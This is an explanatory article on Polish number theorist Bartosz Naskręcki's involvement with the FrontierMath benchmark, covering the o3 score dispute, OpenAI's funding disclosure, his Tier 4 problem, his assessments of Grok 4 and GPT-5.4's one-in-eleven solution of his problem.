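# Bartosz Naskręcki on OpenAI's o3, FrontierMath and later AI models

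## OpenAI's o3 score, the funding disclosure and Naskręcki's recorded response

Bartosz Naskręcki is a number theorist in the Faculty of Mathematics and Computer Science at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, Poland. In 2025 he wrote a problem for the hardest part of FrontierMath, a test of how well AI systems handle advanced mathematics, and has since commented publicly on such systems. He and the American number theorist Ken Ono wrote a commentary on the subject for the journal *Nature Physics*, and his university announced it in *Mathematical discoveries in the age of artificial intelligence*.

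Epoch AI, a nonprofit that researches AI progress, built FrontierMath. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, paid for it. Most of the mathematicians who wrote the first problems did not know about OpenAI's funding. The public learned of it only on the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems.

### How FrontierMath works

The benchmark consists of several hundred original problems, and Epoch AI keeps all but a dozen of them unpublished so that they cannot appear in a model's training text. The subjects range from computation-heavy number theory to category theory. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. Tiers 1–3, the original set, range from undergraduate level to problems for an advanced graduate student. Tier 4, which Epoch AI added in 2025,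 started with 50 research-level problems and has had 43 since a revision in June 2026.

A program marks the answers. The model may reason at length and run Python code, and it then submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often an integer or a symbolic expression. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, regardless of the reasoning. This makes marking easy and objective, but a model can sometimes reach the right number by working out a few small cases and extrapolating from a pattern, without establishing why the answer is right. The problem writers therefore try to choose questions whose answers can't plausibly be guessed without doing the mathematics. In *Reasoning with AI*, a set of slides from mid-2025, Naskręcki wrote that a Tier 4 answer must be unambiguous, checkable by computer and "guess-proof".

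When Epoch AI launched the benchmark in November 2024, the best models solved about 2% of it or less.

### The o3 claim and the retest

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024. It is a reasoning model, a language model trained to work through many intermediate steps before answering. The Decoder reported that OpenAI put o3's FrontierMath score at 25.2%, compared with 2.0% for the previous best. OpenAI had run the test itself, and nobody outside the company could try the model yet.

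*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an early 2025 post by an employee of the European AI Office, reports that Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, was "shocked" the next day and expected o3 to "crush" the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for school students. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, was less impressed with language models in general. Writing on 1 April 2025, Buzzard (2025) called the answers he had seen them give to problems from the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, "abysmal". He also cited the mathematician Daniel Litt's point that guessing a number can be much easier than proving the guess.

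OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and on 18 April Epoch AI published its own test of the released model, which scored about 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* treated the discrepancy as a reason to look harder at AI benchmarks generally. Epoch AI also got a lower score for the smaller o3-mini, 11% compared with the 32% OpenAI had reported on the first attempt with a Python tool.

Epoch AI's scores were two or three times lower than OpenAI's. For o3, one reason is that the two tests used different versions of the model. OpenAI and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs another AI benchmark, both said that the public o3 was tuned for use in products and differed from the version tested in December. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists other possible reasons, all unconfirmed because Epoch AI had no part in OpenAI's runs. OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold (the software that gives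 a model tools and manages its attempts), let the model compute for longer, or used a different set of problems, the 180 that existed in November 2024 instead of the 290 in Epoch AI's later private set.

The change of problems probably cannot explain the whole gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If the later set of 290 problems included all 180 earlier ones, those 45 answers alone would give o3 nearly 16%, even if it failed every new problem. Epoch AI measured about 10%. The same calculation for o3-mini gives 20%, against a measured 11%.

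Computing time looks like a better explanation. In November 2025 Epoch AI increased the amount of text a model may read and write per problem tenfold, because models kept hitting the old limit, so its tests of o3 and o3-mini ran under a much tighter budget than it allows today. Glazer also had some direct evidence, which he gave in a comment on the *Don't over-update* post. He said that OpenAI got its results with drastically longer reasoning than ordinary users could buy, and that the model often used the extra time well, catching and correcting its own mistakes. It continued, he said, until it found a path to a solution it was confident in. If he is right, 25% and 10% can both have been reported honestly. The higher score is what OpenAI could get from an unreleased version of o3 with resources that no customer had, which is fair to report if those conditions are disclosed.

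It is hard to judge from either number how good o3 was at mathematics. In *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a former Olympiad silver medallist describes giving o3-mini a problem from a Hungarian school competition, which was to decide whether a grasshopper can visit every positive integer exactly once while the lengths of its jumps also include every positive integer exactly once. Four ninth-graders and one eighth-grader had solved it that December. o3-mini failed every time he tried, though he used the ordinary chat interface and concedes that OpenAI might have got better results. He suspects that FrontierMath's format is to blame, since problems with numerical answers tend to reward calculation over ideas. A contributor to FrontierMath replied that its problems "vary greatly in guessability", and that this makes a score of 30% or 60% hard to interpret.

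### What Naskręcki said about o3

Naskręcki is not known to have commented publicly on o3 in December 2024 or the following months, either on the 25% claim or on the retest. The press coverage that made him known in Poland appeared in the summer of 2025 and concerned a later model, o4-mini.

Naskręcki's closest text in date to these events is *Eksperymentalne wsparcie tworzenia nowej matematyki z wykorzystaniem metod generatywnych i uczenia maszynowego* ("Experimental support for creating new mathematics using generative methods and machine learning"), an undated project description in Polish that was online by February 2025. In it he considered it very likely that AI would deeply affect mathematics, and he pointed to Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry and FunSearch and to prize competitions for AI mathematics. He may well have written it before o3 existed, so it cannot be treated as a reaction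 to the model. In his mid-2025 slides, Naskręcki called the recent jump in the quality of reasoning models "very clear", but the only OpenAI model he singled out was o4-mini.

Naskręcki had no special reason to comment in December, because accounts of his part in FrontierMath connect him with Tier 4 and not with the problems on which OpenAI tested o3. Science in Poland's *Polish mathematician reveals secrets behind AI test that no human could pass* places him among 30 experts behind the 50 new problems, and Research in Poland (2025) adds that he was the only Pole on that team. More than 60 mathematicians had written the original set, and nothing suggests that he was one of them. The people with a grievance in the funding dispute were those who had signed up earlier.

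### How the funding came out

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath on 7 November 2024. The first four versions of the accompanying paper did not mention OpenAI. On 20 December, about seven hours before OpenAI's livestream on o3, Epoch AI posted a fifth version with the line "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark." A reader could not tell from this that the support was financial or that OpenAI held the problems and their solutions.

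The rest came out in January 2025, when a contractor of Epoch AI published *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on LessWrong, a web forum where many AI safety researchers write. According to the contractor, contributors had signed non-disclosure agreements and been told not to discuss the problems by email or put them into online tools such as Overleaf and Colab. The contractor thought most of them took this to mean that only Epoch AI would ever hold the questions and answers. Some of the paper's named authors probably did not know that OpenAI was paying.

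Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, replied under the post and conceded most of its points. The contract had barred Epoch AI from revealing who the funder was or that the funder had access to the data. Epoch AI had told some, but not all, of the mathematicians that an AI laboratory was paying, and had never named the laboratory. He wrote that Epoch AI should have made openness with contributors a non-negotiable condition of the deal.

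Later that month, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the statements and solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch AI would keep back. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to give the problems to anyone else. Epoch AI also made an admission there that was worse for it than Besiroglu's, which was that the agreement had never stopped it from telling contributors that *an* AI company was the sponsor. The contract therefore explains why nobody was told OpenAI's name, but not why many contributors were told nothing about the sponsor.

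The set of 50 also caused confusion. Besiroglu had written that a hold-out set "unseen" by OpenAI "enables us" to verify results independently. Glazer, writing on Reddit at about the same time, said that Epoch AI was still developing it. According to the later clarification, OpenAI would see the problem statements, and only the solutions would stay hidden. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer wrote scathingly of the benchmark's "collapse" and of secret payments in return for privileged access. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies' claims, told Fortune that OpenAI's presentation of o3 had been "manipulative and disgraceful", a phrase Meyer (2025) used in the headline of *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*.

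Contributors and other readers on LessWrong worried more about how the contributors' work would be used than about the money. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Several people told him to get that in writing. One contributor doubted that even a written promise would help, since it would be hard to check and companies sometimes train on data without noticing.

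Others thought the promise did not address the main concern, because a company can gain from a hard private test without training on it. It can score many experimental versions of a model and keep whatever raises the score, which researchers call hill-climbing. Some contributors had presumably taken part to warn the world about dangerous progress, and they would not have wanted to give OpenAI a better tool for making it. A smaller complaint was about pay, since people will often work for less when they think the client is a nonprofit. Nat McAleese of OpenAI responded publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. One commenter found this believable on timing alone, because OpenAI had received the problems only shortly before it announced o3.

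Epoch AI promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, to publish such arrangements from the start, and to contact existing contributors individually. By then, OpenAI had commissioned another, harder set of problems, which became Tier 4. Naskręcki is therefore among the contributors Epoch AI had promised to inform.

Naskręcki evidently knew of OpenAI's support. On his slide about Tier 4, he called it a "project supported by OpenAI", with Epoch AI conducting the public testing. The phrase is neutral, and he put it alongside the rules for writing problems. He is not on record as criticising or defending the arrangement, and his silence does not show that he approved of it.

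### What OpenAI's access does to the scores

After the disclosure, the 25.2% figure could no longer be considered independent. OpenAI had paid for the test, owned the questions, held the answers, run the model and announced the result, and no outsider could repeat the test. At the time, Glazer believed that the score was legitimate and that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about it, but he said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on problems whose solutions OpenAI did not have. In March 2025 a contributor complained that results on such problems were still not public.

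The disclosure left open whether OpenAI's own models score higher than they should, but it did not show that OpenAI cheated. It also did not make the problems easier or give any other company's model an advantage. One can test for an inflated score, because a model that has absorbed the solutions OpenAI holds should do better on those problems than on the held-out ones.

Epoch AI made this comparison in March 2026 for GPT-5.4 Pro, from the model family that solved Naskręcki's own problem that month. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* also gives the most exact account of which private problems OpenAI can see. OpenAI has access to all 290 in Tiers 1–3, with solutions to 237 of them, and to 28 of the 48 in Tier 4, with solutions to all 28.

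| Problem set | Score where OpenAI has the solutions | Score on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

Neither difference is statistically significant. In Tiers 1–3 the gap is in the direction that would suggest an advantage for OpenAI, but 53 held-out problems are too few to estimate it precisely. A rough 95% interval for the advantage runs from about −4 to +25 points, so a moderate advantage can't be ruled out. The holdout is also weak, because OpenAI has the problem statements and could in principle have worked out its own solutions.

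Tier 4 is the cleaner test, since OpenAI has neither the statements nor the solutions of the 20 problems that Epoch AI keeps. The model solved 11 of those 20 and 7 of the 28 that OpenAI holds, the reverse of what leaked answers would produce. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, showed the same pattern, solving eight problems over two runs, five of them held out. The held-out problems may be easier, which would hide some advantage on the problems OpenAI holds. Still, these results make it hard to believe that memorised solutions account for much of the scores of OpenAI's recent models on Tier 4.

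They cannot settle the question for o3, because OpenAI tested it before Epoch AI had finished its hold-out set. Such a comparison is also poor at detecting hill-climbing. If OpenAI used the benchmark to choose between training methods, and the chosen methods actually made the model better at mathematics, scores would rise on both seen and unseen problems.

### The June 2026 revision

In 2026 many of the problems were found to contain errors, a defect unrelated to who could see them. *Don't over-update* had already reported in 2025 that the very first public example contained a nonsensical formula, which apparently nobody had pointed out in four months. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June Epoch AI released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the original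 350 problems. It corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4 and removed 5 and 7 respectively, which left 338.

When a problem or its stored answer contains an error, the grading program usually marks a good model's correct solution as wrong. Consistent with this, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical" and reports higher scores across the board on the corrected set, with the models in much the same order. The old percentages, including o3's 25.2%, therefore came from a faulty answer key and cannot be compared with scores on the new version. Nobody has published a corrected figure for o3's original run.

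Claude Fable 5, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, led the revised benchmark that June with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. OpenAI has exclusive access to the problems, so Anthropic reached those scores without it. OpenAI has continued to pay for work on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *Funders* now lists the company for developing FrontierMath and for a data audit in 2026.

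## Naskręcki's Tier 4 problem and his judgement of AI in 2025

Epoch AI started on Tier 4 because models were improving quickly on the first three tiers. According to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*, Elliot Glazer had found by April 2025 that o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, could solve about 20% of the original problems. Epoch AI needed research mathematicians to write harder ones, but they were slow to respond. In *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update*, a guest post with input from five other mathematicians, Asok (2025) recalls that Epoch AI's first requests offered money for problems, and that many recipients did not believe the offer or did not care about the money.

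To speed things up, Epoch AI invited about 30 mathematicians to Berkeley, California, for a weekend in May 2025. According to Polish press accounts, Naskręcki was one of them.

### Writing problems against o4-mini

Epoch AI expected each participant to arrive with a problem that tested a technique from their own research. It covered their travel and paid a stipend, which Asok puts at $1,500. An author also earned $7,500 for each problem that o4-mini could not solve. Judges would also award a prize for the best problem, based partly on how long they expected it to remain unsolved by AI.

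The participants worked in small groups for number theory, analysis, algebraic geometry, topology and geometry, and combinatorics. Each problem needed an answer that could be checked but not guessed. It also had to be solvable on an ordinary computer, and its author supplied scripts that found the answer in under an hour. These rules suited some fields better than others, and one geometer found it hard to write anything interesting under them. According to Asok, most participants did not think the resulting problems were research problems. In research, mathematicians rarely know beforehand whether a question has an answer, and knowing that it does can make a great difference.

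The groups spent most of the first day running their drafts through the models and reading the reasoning the models displayed. Sometimes a model got the right answer by solving a much simpler related problem, which Asok compares to an exam answer that deserves a fail. The models searched the literature well, but rewording a problem could confuse them. For example, they might respond differently to an algebraic geometry problem restated in the language of commutative rings, though human specialists move between the two easily. They could not sketch and manipulate a knot diagram. In combinatorics they applied standard methods competently but got stuck when a problem needed several steps and some ingenuity, even when given the right first steps. The organisers told everyone to write for future models too, so authors worried about any problem that a model had come close to solving.

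Ken Ono, who helped lead the meeting and was a paid consultant to Epoch AI, gave o4-mini what he considered a good PhD-level open question in number theory. In about ten minutes, it found the relevant literature, tried a simplified version of the problem and produced a correct solution. "That's frightening," he told Scientific American. Asok is wary of such stories because they spread between the groups and were repeated, and because a fluent answer can look right to someone who doesn't read it closely.

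The two accounts also differ on how secret the meeting was. Scientific American reported that a nondisclosure agreement required participants to communicate only through Signal, an encrypted messaging app, because a language model might scan ordinary email and learn the problems. Asok replies that the agreement covered only information about the problems, and that Epoch AI had advertised the meeting on social media. Polskie Radio's *Polish mathematician helps craft ultra-hard exam to test AI’s limits* (2025) adds that the problem writers tested fragments in incognito mode so that the models would not memorise them, and rejected many proposals when a model found the right approach too quickly.

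The weekend produced ten problems that o4-mini could not solve, so most of the 50 in Tier 4 presumably came from the months before. Because Epoch AI rewarded authors for problems that o4-mini failed, the model was almost bound to score badly on the finished set, and its score is a poor guide to its general ability.

### Naskręcki's own problem

In August 2025, Naskręcki described his Tier 4 problem in an interview with PAP, the Polish Press Agency, which Science in Poland published in English. The problem's answer is a very large number, so that a model could not guess it by chance. His instructions were to invent something completely new, with no solution online. He called the result "essentially my buried scientific work", and his written solution is 13 dense pages long. According to Polskie Radio's version of the interview, he drew on 15 years of research.

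A very large answer rules out a lucky guess, but it gives less protection against the shortcut Asok describes, which goes through an easier problem. The author has to design the problem to prevent that shortcut, and the only way to test the design in 2025 was to try the problem on current models.

Naskręcki thought that even a mathematician with a PhD would need at least a month to find an approach to a Tier 4 problem. Epoch AI has said that these problems can take experts weeks. Both figures are estimates. He also doubted that any mathematician could solve all 50, which is not very surprising, since hardly anyone does research in all the fields they cover.

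### From the June talk to the August interview

Naskręcki was already optimistic about language models around the turn of the year, when he wrote in his Polish project description that they could generate genuinely new mathematical arguments. The description's reading list includes a blog post of 22 December 2024, so he must have finished the text after OpenAI announced o3, even if he drafted parts of it earlier. He does not mention o3.

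He gave his fullest statement of 2025 in a talk at his own faculty on 7 June, a few weeks after the Berkeley meeting. Adam Mickiewicz University's *Data on Campus #3* (2025), the programme for the day, lists the talk among presentations by companies such as Samsung, Roche and Allegro. In his abstract, he said he would show that new techniques were very effective at some types of reasoning and still failed completely at others.

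In the slides, Naskręcki linked the "very clear" recent jump in quality to training. Reasoning models start as ordinary language models and then get a lot of reinforcement learning on reasoning produced by people and machines. He singled out the process reward model, a second model that scores each step of the reasoning rather than only the final answer, so that the first model learns to work problems out rather than guess. He compared the new models, in everyday use, to "an assistant with very specialized qualifications", and said o4-mini was doing very well at generating solutions from the latest mathematics.

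Naskręcki said that models "can't combine two completely separate areas of mathematics" and can't find a meaningful generalisation of a result. They could attempt conjectures of their own, but most of these were quite limited.

Naskręcki then predicted that a reasoning model would completely prove "some serious mathematical hypothesis", or conjecture, by 2028. He also expected models to propose their own conjectures and prove them formally, in a language such as Lean that lets a computer check every step. AlphaGeometry, one of his examples, shows how such a combination can work. Its symbolic engine derives every statement it can from a geometry diagram. If that doesn't produce a proof, a language model adds a point or line to the diagram and the engine tries again, repeating this until it reaches one. The system solved a problem from the 2015 International Mathematical Olympiad this way,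 in 109 steps. According to his last slide, searching for patterns had become easy in "post-AI mathematics", and the task left for people was to come up with the idea.

The university's press release of 29 July, which Research in Poland (2025) published, is much less admiring. It quotes him as saying, "This shows that AI is still like a very advanced calculator", able to perform complex calculations without understanding deep mathematics, and that the skills of Polish mathematicians "cannot be replaced by machines". The release itself, rather than Naskręcki, claims that he had "proved" AI to be a mere calculator and that mathematics remains a stronghold of human intellect.

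The main number in the release is wrong. It says that FrontierMath tested AI on 350 problems and that the best model, o4-mini, solved 6.3% of them. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) had reported two weeks earlier that 6.3% was o4-mini's score on Tier 4 alone. The arithmetic supports Wolf, because Epoch AI tests models on 48 of the 50 Tier 4 problems, having published the other two, and 3 out of 48 is 6.25%. On all 350 problems, 6.3% would mean about 22 correct answers. If o4-mini solved 20% of the easier tiers, it solved about 60 problems in total, and the release understated its overall result by a factor of about three. The 6.3% also came from problems that authors had written to defeat o4-mini.

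The PAP interview appeared in August, and Polskie Radio reported it on the 21st. Naskręcki predicted of Tier 4 that "in just two to three years, the AI will saturate this benchmark", meaning that it would answer most of the problems correctly. This took about ten months. He said that once this happened, one could speak of a model that was "a truly good mathematician". Polskie Radio paraphrased this more cautiously as a reasonably capable mathematical reasoner, so the exact phrase should not be given too much weight.

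He said AI was brilliant at combining existing knowledge but "cannot create new concepts", and that "No current model will figure out how to prove the Riemann hypothesis", a conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers that was then unproved. If models could solve every problem people set them, he said, mathematicians would be left to invent "new, crazy mathematical ideas". He thought people had an advantage there because their ideas come from experiences such as walks, books and plays.

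According to the interview, four of the 50 Tier 4 problems had been solved by then. Epoch AI counted three of its 48 as solved that summer and nine later in the year. All these counts predate Epoch AI's June 2026 revision.

### His assessment of Grok 4

Naskręcki's most detailed comments on a single model are in Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*, from the summer of 2025. xAI, which makes Grok, paid for the evaluation, and Epoch AI kept editorial control. Epoch AI hired Naskręcki and Greta Panova, who works in algebraic combinatorics, to use the model and report their impressions. They used the standard Grok 4, not the slower Grok 4 Heavy.

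He tried it on three advanced topics:

- He asked how to compute the étale cohomology of curves, a way of attaching algebraic invariants to curves defined by polynomial equations. Grok 4 assembled the relevant steps from the literature, and he thought the result a great starting point for a new researcher.
- He asked for the Čech cohomology of a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The method covers a space with overlapping patches and extracts information about its holes from the way they overlap. He described the calculation as "not super hard" but particularly involved. Grok 4 looked up material on the web and eventually pieced it together.
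- He asked about computing the Mordell–Weil group of an elliptic curve over a function field. An elliptic curve is given by a certain kind of cubic equation, and its solutions form a group, because there is a rule for adding two of them to get a third. Here the coordinates of the solutions are functions and not ordinary numbers. Grok 4 organised the literature for this elaborate task well, and he thought that such a blueprint would help researchers test a theory.

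Naskręcki was most impressed by Grok 4's literature search. The model included much more relevant literature than Gemini 2.5 Pro or o4-mini, and he said it might become his "go-to model for first search in the field". He also liked that it tended to test ideas with small Python programs.

Grok 4's weak point was proofs. It tended to give very short answers, and when Naskręcki pressed it for a justification, the reasoning was often "full of gaps". It could also write convincing but wrong proofs, which he considered a serious danger because mathematicians can lose a lot of time on them. On very difficult problems it started searches in many directions with "no clear policy or strategizing", and he wanted users to be able to step in and steer.

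These are one user's impressions, without a fixed set of tasks or scoring, but Panova's were similar. She too found the literature search excellent and the proofs too vague, and she saw the model try many approaches that failed when a problem's real subject was disguised. She trusted its calculations less than he did. On a question from her own research, it found obscure formulas that even experts might not know, then miscalculated the answer.

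### How far his statements agree

Naskręcki's forecasts conflict much less than they seem to, because one is about current models and the other includes future ones. In June he predicted that a model would prove some serious conjecture by 2028. In August he ruled out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by any current model, but many serious conjectures are easier than the Riemann hypothesis.

His view on new concepts is less clear. Even if AI cannot create them, it could still prove a serious conjecture by cleverly combining known methods, and perhaps he had this in mind. But in June he also expected models to make their own conjectures, whereas in August he thought new ideas would still come from people even after machines could solve every problem given to them. He did not say whether he considered this limit permanent.

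He was also inconsistent about how well models combine knowledge. In June he said they could not join two separate areas, in August he said they were brilliant at combining what was known, and in the Grok 4 report he praised the model for finding "connections across mathematical fields". Finding a connection that is already in the literature is much easier than making a new one. This distinction would reconcile the three remarks, but he did not draw it himself.

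The "calculator" line is the hardest to reconcile with his other statements. A calculator cannot find papers that its user has missed or hold what the slides call a "real discussion". The second half of the quotation, that AI does not understand deep mathematics, is closer to his list of failures in June. The setting probably explains much of the difference. The release was publicity for the university, with room for a line or two from him, and it included a misapplied statistic that made AI look weaker than it was. The slides are better evidence of what he thought in 2025, because he wrote them himself and they give details that can be checked against his experience with Grok 4.

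### The commentary with Ken Ono

By early October 2025 Naskręcki had also published his *Nature Physics* commentary with Ono, who had expressed a very different view of AI from the one in the July release. After the Berkeley meeting, Ono told Scientific American that he had been warning colleagues against dismissing AI as "just a computer". He said that in some ways language models were already outperforming most of the best graduate students.

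According to Adam Mickiewicz University's summary, the commentary describes how AI is changing mathematical research by automating proofs and supporting mathematicians' creativity. It discusses the difficulties and opportunities of bringing AI into scientific practice, and stresses that academic mathematicians should help ensure the technology is used responsibly. The July release had presented mathematics as something machines could not take over, whereas in the commentary Naskręcki and Ono treat AI as already part of mathematical work.

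## GPT-5.4 solves Naskręcki's problem in March 2026

Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4 on FrontierMath before OpenAI released it in March 2026. In those tests, it became the first model to solve Naskręcki's Tier 4 problem, succeeding in one of eleven attempts.

### Epoch AI's test

Epoch AI ran GPT-5.4 on Tier 4 at "xhigh", the setting that lets the model reason longest. It then ran the model ten more times to measure pass@10, the share of problems a model solves at least once in ten runs. GPT-5.4 solved 18 of the 48 private problems (38%), including Naskręcki's, which it solved in one of the ten runs.

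GPT-5.4 Pro, a more powerful version, scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4. It did not solve Naskręcki's problem, but it solved another that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author had never seen and skipping much of the intended work. Models had then solved 20 of the 48 Tier 4 problems at least once, up from 17 in Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a report on GPT-5.2 Pro. GPT-5.4 Pro at first made no progress on a separate collection of unsolved research problems, though Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* later credited it with solving one.

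### Naskręcki's posts

Naskręcki responded on X on 5 March: "It finally happened-my personal move 37 or more." The blogger thezvi reproduced the post in full in *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade*. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played move 37 in a 2016 match of the board game Go, in which it beat the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a mistake to many experts at first, but professionals later studied it. Naskręcki was comparing the model's solution to a machine's move that a human expert can admire and learn from.

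Naskręcki called the solution "very nice, clean", and almost human. He wrote that he had felt it coming while testing new models in the previous weeks, but it was still "an eerie feeling to see an algorithm solve a task" he had curated for about 20 years.

He also wrote, "My singularity has just happened". In discussions of AI, the singularity is a hypothetical point after which machines improve too fast for people to follow. In mathematics, a singularity can be a point where a function goes to infinity, and Naskręcki played on this by ending the post with "off to infinity!" He was referring to his own work, for which he now had a tool that, in his view, understood his idea as well as the top experts in the field did.

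Later in March he wrote a longer, more sober post about the eleven runs. *GPT-5.4 Cracked a 20-Year Math Problem*, from Garry's List, reproduces it. The model had tried a slightly different tactic each time, and only one run had reached the conclusion that made the solution possible. Naskręcki took this as a sign of "how fragile the reasoning of LLMs still is". He wrote that one success on a very hard problem might mark the limit of current progress rather than something the model can do in every run. He thought the successful attempt was good mathematics and nicely written, though it needed reformatting to be comfortable to read.

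He could not share the solutions or describe the problem, because Epoch AI was still using it to test models. He did publish a short analysis of the runs, which Epoch AI approved after he removed the critical details.

### Inside the eleven runs

The problem belongs to arithmetic algebraic geometry, which uses geometry to study the whole-number and fractional solutions of polynomial equations. In *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, Naskręcki describes the task as finding the exact value of a sum over a family of algebraic objects. He divides his own solution into seven steps and marks how far each run got on each one.

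| Step | Runs that completed it | Runs that got part of it | Runs that missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find a relevant lower-dimensional structure | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| 2. Compute a key number attached to the objects | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| 3. Recognise that the objects belong to a special class | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| 4. Derive explicit auxiliary objects | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 5. Express the count in terms of those auxiliary objects | 1 | 5 | 5 |
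| 6. Work out which subsets meet the problem's conditions | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 7. Use symmetry to simplify the final calculation | 1 | 1 | 9 |

All eleven runs started with no memory of the others, and they began in much the same way. The model identified some algebraic structure, tried small cases by brute force and worked out how two natural ways of counting solutions were related. This took the first 20–30% of each run. After that, some runs used tools from analytic number theory and others tried to break the objects into simpler components.

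Naskręcki calls the result a "last-mile problem". The failed runs found many of the right pieces but could not put them together into a correct computation. He identifies step 7, the symmetry argument, as the bottleneck, and nine runs missed it completely. But by his marks, the successful run was also the only one to complete steps 3 and 5, so the other ten lacked more than the last step. The best of them completed four of the seven steps.

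Of the ten runs that gave wrong answers, two answered zero because one part of the answer is zero, which they took to mean that nothing satisfied the problem's conditions. Three guessed by extrapolating from small cases, and their guesses were 6.4–6.8% too high. The answer was too large to guess, as Naskręcki had intended. The other five wrote programs that returned wrong numbers.

The correct answer also came from a program rather than a derivation by hand. The model wrote that it was "our best guess" and that it was not fully confident. One reason, according to Naskręcki, was that it could not run its program on the case the problem asked about. Epoch AI's published rules for Tier 4 limit each Python call and the submitted answer to 30 seconds of running time, so the correct program presumably ran fast enough, and it is unclear why the model had not checked it.

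Naskręcki also reports in his analysis that runs that wrote programs scored 5.7 times as high as those that did not, and he suggests that writing code forces more rigorous thinking. The causation could easily go the other way, since writing a useful program requires a fairly good understanding of the problem. The figure of 5.7 is also wrong. The scores listed for the individual runs average 4.0 out of 7 for those that submitted programs and 1.0 for the rest, a ratio of four.

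He produced the analysis with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and described it on X as a semi-automatic summary to be read as a very basic overview. In every failed run, the marks for the separate steps add up to 0.5 to 1 point more than the stated score. The broad pattern is probably right, but the exact scores are not very reliable.

### What one success in eleven supports

One correct answer in eleven suggests a success rate of about 9% per run. At that rate, ten runs would solve the problem at least once about 61% of the time:

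1 − (10/11)¹⁰ ≈ 0.61

At the observed rate, it would take 32 runs to have a 95% chance of at least one correct answer. However, eleven runs are far too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the 95% interval extends from about 0.2% to 41%. Ten runs would produce at least one correct answer only about 2% of the time at the bottom of that range, and almost always at the top.

The 9% is also likely to be too high, because this problem attracted attention only after a run had solved it. Before GPT-5.4, about 30 Tier 4 problems had not been solved by any model, and the eleven runs at xhigh are known to have solved one of them. That is roughly the result expected if the model had a 0.3% chance per run on each problem. The problems surely differ in difficulty, and Naskręcki's may have been well within the model's range, but dividing the one success by eleven will still tend to overstate the model's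 chance of solving it.

The successful run is still strong evidence of capability rather than a lucky guess. GPT-5.4 completed all seven steps, and Naskręcki, who wrote the problem and knows the intended solution best, thought the mathematics was good.

The result is much weaker evidence that a mathematician could have relied on GPT-5.4 for this kind of work. Epoch AI had the right answer on file and could tell when a run reached it. Someone using the model on a new question would have had eleven attempts and no answer to check them against. Agreement between runs would have misled them, since the three guesses fell within half a percentage point of one another and were all wrong. The model's stated confidence would not have helped either, because its output expressed doubt in every run.

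Naskręcki expected later models to be reliable, because in his experience such "early birds" come shortly before a radical change in quality. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, which reports 32 runs of the earlier GPT-5, relies on much the same assumption, that if a model can find the right ideas for a problem even occasionally, its successors are more likely to solve it every time.

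Later scores on Tier 4 support him. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* put GPT-5.5, the next model in the series, at about 75%, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 97.6% for the model of that name, or 40 of the 41 private problems now in the set. Some of the increase since March comes from the June revision, and Epoch AI has not said whether it corrected or removed Naskręcki's problem. If his problem is still in the set, GPT-6 Astra very probably solved it, but the overall score doesn't show how often the model would do so in repeated runs.

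### Whether OpenAI had seen the problem

It is not publicly known whether Naskręcki's problem is one of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI holds or one that Epoch AI withholds. Garry's List states that it was withheld but gives no source, and neither Epoch AI's announcement nor Naskręcki's analysis says so.

The runs give some indirect evidence that the model had not memorised the answer, since a model that had would be unlikely to have answered zero twice and missed by more than 6% three times. The runs cannot rule out that OpenAI benefited in a subtler way from having the problem, such as by training on similar material.

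### "A 20-year problem" and "a converted sceptic"

Most press accounts added two doubtful claims. One is that the problem was 20 years old. Naskręcki submitted it in May 2025, so it was about ten months old when GPT-5.4 solved it, and he had already solved it himself. According to NDTV, he had spent nearly two decades crafting it, and the headline in Garry's List could suggest that mathematicians had been stuck on it for that long.

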